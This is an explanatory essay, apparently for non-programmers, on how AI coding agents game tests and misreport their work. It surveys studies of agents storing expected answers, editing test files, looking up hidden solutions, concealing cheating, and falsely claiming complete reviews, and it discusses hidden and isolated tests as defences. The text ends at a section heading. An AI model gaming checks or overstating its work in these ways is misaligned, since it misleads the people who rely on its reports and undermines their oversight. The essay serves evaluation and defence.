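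Gui concludes that the models learned the habit in training environments that did leak their answers. The models kept searching even though no search could succeed, which fits this explanation. But human programmers also search a project's history when they are stuck, often for good reasons, so looking there is weaker evidence of cheating than looking for the hidden tests.

Gaming clustered on hard problems in the study above, but Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found one of the highest rates on easy programming problems. Every problem in their study had a faulty test, so honest work couldn't pass even when the problem was easy. In both studies, agents tended to game the test when honest work would not pass it.

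Repeated tries already make passes on hard tasks less trustworthy. If agents also look for shortcuts mainly when they are stuck, passes on those tasks are the most likely to be gamed.

### Rates in real sessions

Researchers prepared the situations in all of these tests. The best evidence from ordinary work is Zhang's study of about 8,600 sessions, but its figure of about 2% for serious misrepresentation needs a qualification.

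| Sessions | Seriously misrepresented success | Seriously evaded monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Public collection | 1.8% of 4,788 | 1.9% of 4,990 |
| Transluce's own work | 0.1% of 3,627 | 0.0% of 3,671 |

The 2% rate applies only to the public collection. Across all sessions, the rate is about 1% for each behavior. The two collections had different users, tasks and models, so we can't tell why their rates were so far apart. For the same reason, Zhang warns against using the data to compare models.

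An AI judge counted the cases, and Zhang had tuned its instructions to avoid false alarms in serious cases. A case counted as serious if the misbehavior was blatant and persistent, or if it had major consequences, such as deploying unreviewed code. The table leaves out milder exaggeration. Its two categories include sessions in which agents disabled tests after reasoning that they shouldn't, but also sessions in which agents falsely claimed that a reviewer had approved the work. The table therefore doesn't give a rate of test gaming comparable to METR's.

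### How accepted shortcuts spread

Accepted code usually stays in a project, and the next agent to work there will read it. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when that code contains a trick for passing tests. Their first step was to create agents that gamed tests. They gave small models documents about how the testing software works, then trained them with tests that could be fooled. The models came to pass those tests more often than they passed a stricter checker that the tricks couldn't fool.

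Hu and colleagues then showed some of the accepted programs to models that had not had this training, as examples to consult while solving different problems. They counted a new program as gamed only if it contained a known trick, passed the ordinary tests and failed the strict ones. The table gives the share of gamed programs for one of the tricks.

| Model writing the new code | Shown 3 accepted programs | Shown 10 accepted programs |
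|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.8% | 76.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5% | 84.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1% | 17.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.2% | 40.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.4% |

The models that copied the trick most were far more capable than the small ones that had learned it in training. Most of the other models with public weights almost never copied it, but this may be because they couldn't recognize the trick or make it work. A second trick spread less, reaching 28% at most. Hu and colleagues think this is because it looked out of place in a solution, while the first looked like ordinary testing tools that a programmer might reuse.

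The experiments also included chains in which each model saw only its predecessor's accepted programs. On the full set of tasks, honest solutions gradually replaced the trick. On hard tasks, which had few honest solutions, the trick sometimes survived after the original agent had left the chain, and in one model's chains it became more common. The comments justifying it also became more frequent and more persuasive. In another experiment, AI coordinators that assigned tasks came to favor the gaming agents, presumably because those agents passed more often.

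These percentages don't describe an ordinary workplace, because Hu and colleagues deliberately used tests that were easy to fool, and the spread was close to zero when they gave the original agents only the documents or only the training. But the experiment shows that a false pass can cause damage beyond the job where it occurs. If the bookkeeper accepts a program with stored totals and later asks an agent to add a program for delivery notes in the same style, the agent may store totals in the new program too.

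### A measurement that depended on how cheating was counted

METR is best known for its time horizon, the length of task that an AI model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model that succeeds in half of its runs on two-hour tasks, and less often on longer ones, has a time horizon of two hours. Companies, journalists and governments have used the figure to track AI progress.

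In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had run with the same agent software. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reported that the model exploited bugs in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions and tried to conceal what it had done.

METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours when it counted cheating runs as failures, as it normally does, and at more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. The lower figure put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, while the higher one would have put it far ahead of both. METR considered neither figure a reliable measure of what the model could do.

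Counting cheating runs as either failures or successes distorts an agent's success rate, because those runs don't show how the agent would have done without cheating. Suppose an agent succeeds honestly in 30 of 100 runs on long tasks, fails in 30 and cheats in 40. Its success rate is 30% if the cheating runs count as failures and 70% if they count as successes. Leaving them out gives 50%, but this assumes the agent would have done as well on the tasks where it cheated as on the others, and agents seem to cheat mostly when they are stuck.

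The difference is larger when measured as a time horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds 50% of the time. If an agent's success rate falls by 10 percentage points each time task length doubles, adding 40 points at every length extends the time horizon by four doublings, making it 16 times as long. The two time-horizon figures for GPT-5.6 Sol differ by a factor of about 24.

Only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's collection were meant to take 16 hours or more, so a figure of 270 hours would have been unreliable even for a model that didn't cheat.

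### Are newer models more honest?

Some of the latest models cheat much less in tests. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker compares 20 models in 25 scenarios and reports the share of runs in which each one cheated. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest rate, 0.8%. Faisal reports rates of 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

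A company's newer models also tend to cheat less than its older ones. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and its successor Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, while Google's Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0% to 19.5%, well below the older Gemini 3.8 Flash. This is good evidence that developers can reduce the kinds of cheating that the scenarios cover. The differences between the top and bottom of the list are too large to be chance, but closer comparisons are uncertain. The plausible range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so it could cheat about as rarely as OpenAI's best models or hardly less than the best Gemini 4 model.

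Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so that they don't end up in training data. It says it pays for the public tests itself, although it also sells private ones to AI developers. Its definition of cheating covers more than gaming a test. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a large file another team was still using, and didn't report the deletion.

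An average over 25 scenarios can hide how unevenly a model cheats. A model that cheats in 4% of runs in every scenario scores 4%, and so does a model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the other 24. A customer whose work resembles that one scenario would see far more cheating from the second model. Real results are often this uneven. o3 gamed 0.7% of its HCAST runs but every run of one RE-Bench task. On peralice's own benchmark, Fable 5.2 almost never cheated in most environments but cheated often in two, for an average of about 10%.

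More runs of the same scenarios would make each model's average more precise, but they can't show what it does in other situations. Even if the 25 scenarios were a random sample of all the situations in which people use agents, there would be about a 5% chance that the test included none of the situations in which a model cheats, if it cheats in 11% of them. The scenarios are not a random sample, because researchers wrote them around the kinds of cheating they already knew.

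Other tests can also rank the same models differently. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for banned shortcuts in its cybersecurity tests, using an AI monitor that may have missed some cases. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 12.6% of its 475 runs and the older GPT-5.4 in 14.1% of its 475, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. That difference could easily be chance, but GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't stand out in these tests as it did in METR's.

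A low cheating rate may also mean that a model has become better at recognizing tests or at hiding what it does. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so openly, and said it could become more concerned if future models showed much less bad behavior. In its earlier work on o3, METR explained that if developers penalize a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating, the model may stop cheating or may learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses. Gui's results from November 2026 suggest that cheating had not disappeared, since nearly all the models in that study still went looking for answers when the problems were hard enough.

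Even if 0.8% is accurate, someone accepting work needs to know what share of the passes are gamed, which depends on how hard the tasks are. Suppose an agent games 0.8% of its runs and all of those pass. Gamed runs then make up less than 1% of passes on tasks the agent solves honestly 90% of the time, but about 14% on tasks it solves honestly only 5% of the time. That share would be even higher if the agent cheats more when it is stuck.

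## Whether people without the skill can spot a gamed result

Suppose the bookkeeper lets a coding agent write her invoicing program. She sees ten matching totals and a message that the work is done. To judge how far to trust the pass, she may have to run a check, choose a check that would expose bad work, and notice when a pass is suspicious.

A bookkeeper who can't program can still check an invoicing program by entering an order and judging whether the total is right. Choosing which orders to test is harder. She knows that some goods carry a reduced tax rate and can include them, but she may never have heard that a program can go wrong by rounding each line of an invoice instead of the sum. How easily she notices a gamed result depends on the trick. She might spot that a program prints the total before she has entered the quantities, but probably not that it has changed the spreadsheet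 she uses to compare totals.

A well-chosen check can be more useful than many ordinary ones. Suppose 2% of the firm's orders include goods at a reduced rate, and the program gets only those orders wrong. Ten orders picked at random would have an 18% chance of exposing the fault. One order chosen for its reduced-rate goods would always expose it, and entering that order takes no more skill than entering any other.

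### Knowing the right answer

Beginners find it easier to say what a program should do than to work out what it does. Zi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *I Would Have Written My Code Differently*, gave five small tasks each to 32 students who had taken one programming course. For each task, the students read a description and wrote down the right output for three inputs. They then read an AI-written program for the task and predicted its outputs. They got all three right outputs in 59.3% of the tasks, but correctly predicted all three of the program's outputs in only 32.5%.

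One task was to spell each word in a list backwards and then sort the results. Given "ab" and "ca", the program should produce "ac" and "ba". A faulty version reversed the words again after sorting, so it would produce "ca" and "ab". Anyone who ran it on those two words could see the mistake, but someone who only read the code would have to notice one extra line.

Although the researchers had reminded the students that the programs might contain bugs, 29 of the 32 at least once predicted the output they thought was right when the program would have produced something else. They seem to have assumed that the code worked. A beginner can therefore probably check a program better by running it on a few cases than by reading it.

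But in about 40% of the tasks, the students failed to give all three correct outputs, so beginners can get the outputs wrong too. The bookkeeper should do better, since she knows invoices much better than the students knew these exercises.

Many people who could check a result don't. *Vibe coding* means describing software to an AI system and judging the result mainly by using it. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025), a review of 101 informal sources, found that vibe coders often skipped testing, trusted the code uncritically or left the checking to the AI. *From Prompting to Verification* (2026), a survey of 162 non-coders, novices and professional developers, found that all three groups were aware of the risks but that their ability to evaluate and debug the code depended on experience, so warning people without that experience that AI makes mistakes won't by itself help them find the mistakes.

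### A model that learned what people test

Even people who can program often choose tests that bad programs will pass. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people approve of. In a pilot, the people judging programs wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided complicated inputs. To imitate this, the researchers rewarded a small coding model whenever its program passed the two easiest tests for a problem.

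Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, all experienced in Python, then judged programs that the model had written before and after this training. They had ten minutes for each program, could write and run their own tests, and didn't know which version of the model had written it. They earned $9 for a correct judgement made with full confidence and $1 for a wrong one. The researchers had hired 20 people and kept these ten after a trial round, dropping those who cheated or were too careless.

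The study also included a reading task, in which 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long text. The researchers tried two reward models for this task, one trained on people's general preferences between chatbot answers and one trained on judgements specific to the task.

| Task | Judgements that were wrong, before and after training | Wrong answers accepted, before and after training |
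|---|---|---|
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |

The training hardly changed how often the model was right, but it made the model's wrong answers more convincing. If half of the programs were correct and the judges accepted 80% of the correct ones, an accepted program would be correct 73% of the time before the training and 63% of the time after it.

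The judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the untrained model's (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. But wrong programs from the trained model could pass all three to five tests that a judge wrote, while those from the untrained model typically failed the first. One judge was completely confident in a program after it passed four tests, though it passed only 26.8% of the full set for that problem.

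The trained model had never seen the judges' tests, but it didn't need to, because they covered much the same things as the two easiest tests. The judges' verdicts correlated at 0.59 with the results of those two tests, almost as closely as with each other (0.63), but at only 0.49 with whether the program was right. Secrecy may not protect the bookkeeper much if her ten invoices are the ones most people would pick.

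The trained model's programs were also harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer of the small functions programmers use to break up a task, so the judges had to rely more on their tests. The programs also contained fewer of the obvious errors that the judges looked for first.

Wen and colleagues trained another version of the model, rewarding it only for programs that passed every available test, an average of 34 per problem. This version wrote more correct programs, and its incorrect ones misled the judges far less. The harm therefore seems to have come from rewarding easy tests, not from reinforcement learning itself.

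The programming result is statistically fragile because it rests on only ten judges. Nine of them made more mistakes after the training, but the rise in their error rates was barely significant (*p* = 0.049).

### The dispute over that experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the experiment's code and found problems that the original paper hadn't mentioned. In the reading task, the training software cut the stories so short that in 86% to 88% of cases they no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models never saw the stories. A model trained under these conditions can learn to make its answers convincing but not correct.

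They repeated the training with the general reward model, but used full stories and a newer language model, and made some smaller changes. The share of right answers rose from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%.

In another run, they reintroduced the cuts but kept the newer model. The model learned little, but unlike in the original run, its accuracy didn't fall as its reward rose. At one point the critique says that missing information entirely explains the original training result, but this run suggests that the change of model or one of the smaller changes mattered too.

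Wen and colleagues replied that the limits were deliberate, since people with little time can't check long texts either, and that cutting texts is common in training software. They stand by their conclusion but accept that the extent to which the misleading behavior was unintended is debatable. The reply is only partly convincing, because the human judges in the reading task had the text in front of them.

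These objections apply less to the programming result, though the software cut off part of the problem in roughly a third of cases, and a limit on program length may have pushed the model toward dense code that is hard to read. Chandna and colleagues didn't retrain the programming model or repeat any of the human judging. They would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect on programming.

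The critique casts serious doubt on the reading task as evidence that ordinary training produces models that mislead people, but it doesn't change the result for programs. Ten careful people who could program accepted almost half of the wrong programs from a model that had learned to pass easy tests. This is discouraging for the bookkeeper, because she would be choosing her tests with less knowledge than they had.

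In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues trained two models on grade-school mathematics problems, one to write correct solutions that a weaker model could check and the other to write wrong solutions that the weaker model would accept. As training went on, people with limited time got better at judging the first model's solutions and worse at judging the second's. Developers can therefore train a model to make its work easier to check. They also found a tension between getting more answers right and keeping the solutions easy to follow. The models were much weaker than today's, and the people judging the solutions could presumably have solved the problems themselves.

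### Letting software choose the tests

If choosing tests is the hard part, software could choose them, and the checker would only have to say what the right answer is. *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool called TiCoder that works this way. A language model writes several candidate programs and several tests, and TiCoder asks the user about the tests. For example, if the user wants a program that recognizes two lowercase words joined by an underscore, TiCoder may ask whether the program should accept "aa_bb_cc". If the user says no, TiCoder discards every candidate that accepts that string.

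The tool starts with the test that splits the candidates most evenly. To find it, the tool runs each test on all the candidates and divides the size of the smaller group, passing or failing, by the size of the larger. With ten candidates, a test that five pass scores 1, and a test that nine pass scores 0.11. When a test splits the candidates evenly, either answer the user gives eliminates about half of them.

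Fifteen programmers tried to pick the correct program from five candidates, four of which had bugs. They succeeded 40% of the time without help and 84% of the time when they first confirmed or rejected two proposed tests. Those tests removed one or two bad programs, but guessing among the remaining three or four would succeed only 25% to 33% of the time, so the smaller choice alone can't explain the gain.

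In a third version, the programmers had to supply the right output for each test themselves and succeeded 64% of the time, which was not significantly better than having no help. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a list, counting from 0, so the answer for the list 1, 2, 4, 6 is 0. Everyone who saw this answer accepted it, but half of those who had to work it out wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues warn that people might also have accepted 3 if the tool had proposed it. But in another task, everyone rejected the two proposed answers, both of which were wrong.

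This division of labor would suit the bookkeeper, who could say whether 412.60 is the right total for an order that the software had picked. But all 15 participants were programmers, and the tool can find a fault only if the candidates differ on it. If every candidate ignores reduced tax rates, they will all produce the same wrong total for a reduced-rate order, and the tool will score that test 0. A producer optimizing for acceptance could also propose only tests that its program passes, so the proposals should come from a person or system that gains nothing from a pass.

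### What people miss when they know the business

The bookkeeper knows about reduced tax rates but may not think of them. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) tested people in a similar position. They asked ten marketing and sales professionals, none with professional experience in programming or data science, to find shortcomings in eight AI analyses of a television maker's sales. The participants read plain-language explanations of what the AI had done, and the researchers had checked these explanations against the code. Every task included a warning that the AI often made mistakes, and the three best performers earned a $6 bonus on top of the $8 fee.

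No flaw was obvious to all ten marketing professionals, and each of them missed some that could have led to bad decisions. In one task, the AI had to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tried only $1,000. Five of the ten noticed. In another, it explained sudden peaks in sales without mentioning holidays, and most of the ten missed the omission.

They were better at spotting a wrong step than a missing one. This makes a gamed result harder for them to catch, because the fault is often something the producer left out, such as credit notes or a tax rate. People also seem to find it hard to apply what they know about their own business when a result is explained to them in technical terms.

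A second survey, with 18 participants, divided the explanations into clear steps. Eight of the nine people who saw the pricing task in this form noticed that the AI had tried only one price. When the explanation also listed alternative methods for each step, only four of nine did. On other tasks, people who saw the alternatives found more flaws. With so few participants, the survey can't show which format is better overall, but it suggests that a longer explanation can make an obvious mistake harder to notice.

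These participants read explanations and had no program to try out. With a working program, people can see many faults without programming skill, but they have to think of the action that reveals them. Vir, Chilton and colleagues (2026), in *FlowCheck*, built four web applications with each of three AI systems and found 23 different failures in applications that seemed to work. In the photo galleries, for instance, reloading the page attached the user's list of favorites to different pictures. They also describe a shop that displays "Discount applied!" but leaves the total unchanged, which a user would notice only by looking at the total.

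The researchers found the failures by comparing each application with expectations they had written down before the AI built it. The bookkeeper could likewise list the kinds of order her firm handles before she sees the program or reads the agent's account of it. Her list would then come from her own knowledge of the business, although none of these studies tested whether non-programmers catch more faults this way.

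No experiment published by late 2026 seems to have trained a model to pass checks by people who couldn't do the work themselves, so we don't know how many gamed results a non-expert would accept. The studies of beginners, business users and TiCoder didn't let the producer learn from what its judges accepted, and the experiments that did train a model to pass a check used judges who had the skill. The rate for non-experts could well be higher than the 47.9% among programmers, but non-experts might also choose odder tests that a model hasn't learned to pass.

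### Noticing that a pass is suspicious

A checker who knows only her own field can still spot some gamed results. If a clerk got the total wrong on one of the ten old invoices, a correct program will match only the other nine, while a program with stored totals will match all ten, so ten matches would be a worse sign than nine. The bookkeeper could also change one of the filed totals on purpose before handing them over. This would expose a producer who had copied the answers, but not one who had ignored reduced tax rates.

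Asking how a result was produced can reveal other warning signs. A Kenyan parent, for example, can ask how many pupils took the exam. With software, though, much of the evidence is in the code and the record of what the agent did, which usually take technical skill to read.

Skilled people who see the whole record mostly agree about what counts as gaming. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026), three software engineers who use coding agents daily reviewed records of agents' work, some of which contained gaming. Their agreement was 0.82 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They rejected more of the records in categories that call for judgement, such as tricks that manipulate how a program runs.

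In *hacktrace* (2026), one person reviewed 305 coding runs without knowing how an AI judge had classified them, and disagreed with the judge on 9. In 5 of those, the agent had edited the file containing the tests, and the reviewer didn't count this as a shortcut. The reviewer used a language model to help interpret the code but made every final decision. The bookkeeper could use a language model this way too, but the study doesn't show how well that would work for someone who can't tell when the model is wrong.

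### Reports of work that never happened

The bookkeeper can read only the agent's own report without help, and these reports are often wrong. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) collected about 340 false claims from real sessions, and 69% of them overstated what the agent had achieved. One agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had put the finished code in the wrong copy of the project. Another reported that all its changes were in place, although some controls on the page still worked the old way. A user could have found the second mistake by clicking through the page, but finding the first requires knowing something about how programmers share code.

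A tool's claim to have checked its own work may also be unreliable. *Recursively Testing and Vibe Debugging a Google AI Studio Generated Vibe-Coded Database* (2026) describes one non-developer and one developer testing an AI-built application. After every change, the tool reported that it had verified the code, yet the team kept finding errors. The non-developer did about 80% of the work, and the paper concludes that even non-developers can obtain a bug-free application this way. One case can't show that, especially since a developer helped.

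*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) presents OverclaimBench, a set of tests that measures how often agents' reports claim work the agents didn't do. The researchers gave 12 models five reviewing jobs, such as a security audit of a billing service, and checked the record of each run to see which files the agent had opened. A file counted as opened if the agent had seen even one line that appeared nowhere else.

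Agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete reviews, the report was misleading because the agent either claimed to have read everything or didn't mention the unopened files. That rate ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna, and more capable models did no better than weaker ones from the same company.

In total, 366 runs opened every file, and 409 falsely claimed a complete review. Even if all 366 had also claimed a complete review, only 47% of all such claims would have been true.

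The researchers had also planted defects in the files, to see whether skipping files mattered.

| What happened in the run | Planted defects that the agent missed |
|---|---|
| It opened every file | 32.4% |
| It skipped files and didn't mention this | 42.0% |
| It skipped files and claimed a complete review | 58.2% |
| It skipped files and said so | 76.8% |

Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed the most defects, but users could at least see from the report that it was incomplete. A checker who prefers the more confident report may reject the honest one and accept one from an agent that missed more than half of the defects.

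These rates don't apply to ordinary work. The researchers made the jobs demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce false claims. They also developed the jobs mostly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have made that model's results look worse. Serious misrepresentation was much rarer in the real sessions Zhang studied.

Smyth and colleagues suspect that training rewards reports that look finished, but they didn't test this. OpenAI has blamed false claims by its model o3 on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. It says it reduced the problem by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, but their reports were still misleading in 93.6% of incomplete reviews.

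When agents had to hand parts of a review to helper agents, more reviews covered every file, but the reports didn't become more reliable. Among the reviews that were still incomplete, 83% to 100% were misleading, depending on the model.

The bookkeeper can ask how many files there were and how many the agent opened without understanding code, and a simple program can count both from the record. Comparing the two numbers would have exposed every false claim of a complete review in OverclaimBench. But the number of files opened is also a proxy for how much the agent read. In 17.8% of the runs where the agent opened every file, it read less than half of the lines, and an agent trying to satisfy the count could open every file and read only one line of each.

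## Hiding and protecting the tests

If the bookkeeper can't reliably recognize a gamed result, she can still make one harder to produce. She can stop the programmer from changing the spreadsheet that compares the totals, and she can hide the ten invoices. Experiments with coding agents suggest that her choice of which invoices to hide matters more than it seems to.

### Tests the producer can change

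In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built tasks that no agent could pass while following its instructions. They took 103 programming-contest problems and 349 bugs from real software projects, then had a language model change the tests so they contradicted the task descriptions. In one version, a single test expected a wrong answer, such as 3 instead of 2. In the other, the correct test stayed and a second test contradicted it. The instructions told agents to follow the description and leave the tests alone, but the agents could read and edit the test files, as they often can in ordinary work.

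GPT-5 passed 76% of the bug-fixing tasks that had one wrong answer and 54% of those with contradictory tests. On contest problems with one wrong answer, it passed only 2.9%.

Claude models mostly passed by editing the tests. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of tricks, such as counting how often a test had called the program and giving a different answer the second time. Making the test files read-only therefore worked well against Claude Opus 4.1 but didn't block the other tricks. Unlike hiding the tests, it didn't reduce honest success, so there is little reason not to do it.

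Making the test files read-only gives little protection if the producer also runs the evaluation. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models 38 tasks, each with two scorers. The agent could read the first scorer and sometimes edit it. The second ran in isolation and recalculated the result on data the agent never had. Without being told to cheat, the agents gamed the evaluation in 30.5% of runs on open-ended research tasks and 2.9% of runs on narrower programming tasks. In one of the tasks they gamed most often, the agent itself had to write the evaluation and report the score.

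Agents could read a scorer in both kinds of task, so we can't infer from the tenfold difference how much isolation would reduce gaming. The difference may reflect how much of the evidence the agents produced themselves, but access to the scorer probably contributed. In 27 of the 51 runs where Huang and colleagues could identify when the gaming started, it started after the agent discovered something such as exposed answers or a lenient scoring rule. METR had suspected something similar of o3.

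An isolated scorer gives the checker a result that the agent had less chance to influence, though the agent can still game the scorer it can reach. For the bookkeeper, isolating the scorer means running the ten orders herself instead of accepting the programmer's report that they all matched.

### Tests the producer can see

When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests completely, gaming fell almost to zero. This was partly inevitable, because an agent has no reason to give the 3 that a faulty test expects unless it can see the test. The result shows that hiding tests stops agents from fitting their work to known answers, but not that hidden tests would expose a program that leaves out a case nobody tested.

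Hiding the tests also reduced the agents' success on the original, solvable tasks. Visible tests help honest producers find their own mistakes and show them what the checker requires. A programmer who can study ten old invoices may notice that the firm subtracts the discount before adding tax, a rule the bookkeeper forgot to mention.

Zhong and colleagues also tried two changes that left the tests visible. The table shows the share of impossible tasks, all with contradictory tests, that each model passed.

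| Change | Tasks | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | Contest problems | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | Bug fixes | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter instructions | Bug fixes | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Option to call in a person | Bug fixes | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to call in a person | Bug fixes | o3 | 49% | 12% |

The strict instructions required agents to stop and explain if they found a flawed test, and not to shape their code around the tests. Earlier evidence suggested that instructions work better when they name the loophole. The strict instructions described the agents' situation exactly but made little difference on real software projects, perhaps because a large project offers more ways to justify a shortcut. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 kept the outdated behavior that a faulty test required, and explained that this preserved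 compatibility with older code.

The option to call in a person worked much better for OpenAI's models than for Claude Opus 4.1, and it reduced honest success only slightly. It may have helped because it ended the run. Without it, an agent that submitted honest work kept getting failed test results. Averaged over all the models, allowing repeated submissions raised honest success from 80% to 83% and gaming from 33% to 38%.

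A hidden test also has to be hidden everywhere the producer can look. NIST, the US standards agency, describes how the AI company Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers on the internet. When Scale AI blocked Hugging Face, a website that hosted many of the benchmarks, the models' performance fell by about 15%. The bookkeeper has the same problem if she locks ten invoices in a drawer while copies remain in the firm's files.

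### Which tests to hide

The simplest way to choose hidden tests is to set some aside at random. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) did this in *EvilGenie* with 154 hard contest problems. They removed 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, without telling the agents. A program that only memorized the visible answers should then fail the hidden tests.

Three commercial coding agents attempted the problems. On the 145 problems with sound tests, nine of their programs passed every visible test but failed a hidden one. Two of the nine contained stored answers, three used a shortcut that worked for many inputs but not all, and four were genuine attempts that ran too slowly or missed an unusual case. Three more programs with shortcuts passed the hidden tests. The hidden tests therefore caught memorized answers but missed half of the shortcuts, and four of the nine programs they flagged were false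 alarms.

AI judges that read the problem and the finished program did better. On the same 145 problems, GPT-5 wrongly flagged one legitimate program and caught every known case of gaming. But the researchers had only about a dozen confirmed cases, and they mainly reviewed programs that a judge or test had already flagged, so they could have missed gaming that no detector caught.

Zhong and colleagues had AI models review records of agents passing impossible tests. The reviewers caught 86% to 89% of the gaming on contest problems, where the programs are short. On the bug-fixing tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 caught 42% to 50% and Claude Opus 4 caught 57% to 65%.

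Random hidden tests added little in EvilGenie because they came from the same collection as the visible ones, so any kind of case missing from the collection was missing from both. Suppose the bookkeeper takes 30 old orders, shows the programmer 20 and hides 10. The hidden orders will expose a program that has only stored the totals for the 20 visible orders. But if none of the 30 orders contains reduced-rate goods, the hidden ones can't reveal that the program ignores the reduced rate. Someone who can read the code might notice the missing rate without such an order.

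*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) has 30 tasks, ranging from a program that reads a common data format to the core of an operating system. The visible tests check features one at a time, while the hidden tests mostly combine them. In the database task, for example, separate visible tests check whether the program can join two tables, group the rows and filter the groups. A hidden test may ask for all three in a single query. The task description requires the features to work together.

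Agents passed nearly all of the visible tests in most settings, but often far fewer of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues measured how far the hidden pass rate fell below the visible one. The largest gap was 21 percentage points on tasks with a reference solution of under 10,000 lines of code, and 100 points on tasks with more than 25,000 lines. Claude Code's typical gap was about 43 to 48 points, depending on how the software around the agent chose which version to improve next.

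Stronger models had smaller gaps. A customer comparing agents by their visible scores would have missed this, because those scores were almost the same for weak and strong models.

The two studies used such different tasks that we can't attribute the whole contrast to the choice of hidden tests. Large programs, for example, have more parts that can fail to work together. Still, random hidden tests mainly reveal whether a producer memorized the visible cases, while SpecBench's tests also check whether the program can do something the visible tests didn't require.

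### Gaming or unfinished work

Zhao and colleagues call their measure the reward hacking gap. One clear example of reward hacking was a program that was supposed to translate the programming language C into instructions a computer can run. The agent had stored the expected outputs of the visible tests in a 2,900-line table, and the program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

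Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real translator that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The software that chose between versions used only the visible scores, so it kept the table.

Such deliberate tricks were rare, however. In most failures, the program missed unusual cases or had features that worked separately but not together. One database program passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues say this resulted from working toward tests of single features and wasn't deliberate.

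An unfinished program can also have a large gap without any gaming. Suppose each feature works 95% of the time, whether or not anyone is testing it, and failures are independent. The program will pass 95% of tests that use one feature, 81% of tests that use four, and 60% of tests that use ten. The gap between the one-feature and ten-feature tests is 35 points.

Zhao and colleagues also tested a C translator that Claude Opus 4.6 had written for another project under human supervision. Nobody had optimized it for SpecBench, but it still had a gap of 14.5 points. It handled more than 97% of the valid programs that combined features. Most of its failures came from accepting invalid programs, an error that the tests used in its development had never checked for. Zhao and colleagues count this as reward hacking too, but it looks more like the neglect of untested work in Holmstrom and Milgrom's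 model, which can happen without the producer intending to deceive.

One of their experiments helps to show whether the agent neglected to combine features or was unable to. They added visible tests that combined features, but did not change the hidden tests. On one database task the gap fell from 35 points to 9, which suggests that the agent could do the work but had lacked a reason to. On the C task the gap grew by 25 points, and on several others it hardly changed, probably because combining the features was difficult. A cleaner experiment would give some agents only the description, with no visible tests, and compare their hidden scores with those of agents given both.

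An earlier version of the research, on short programs for graphics chips, offers some evidence that optimization contributes to the gap. The success rate on the visible speed test was 26 percentage points higher than the success rate in realistic use after 10 rounds of improvement, and 58 points higher after 100 rounds. If the programs had only been unfinished, more work should have narrowed the gap. But part of the increase could come from programs that hadn't yet become faster on either test after 10 rounds.

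NIST argues that a measurement is invalid when a solution violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of the model's intent. The same rule is sensible for deciding whether to accept work. A program that gets discounted credit notes wrong is a bad invoicing program whether the programmer gamed the check or ran out of time. The cause matters when the bookkeeper decides what to do next, because more time may fix an unfinished program but could give a programmer who games the check more chances to do so.

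### Tests that reject good work

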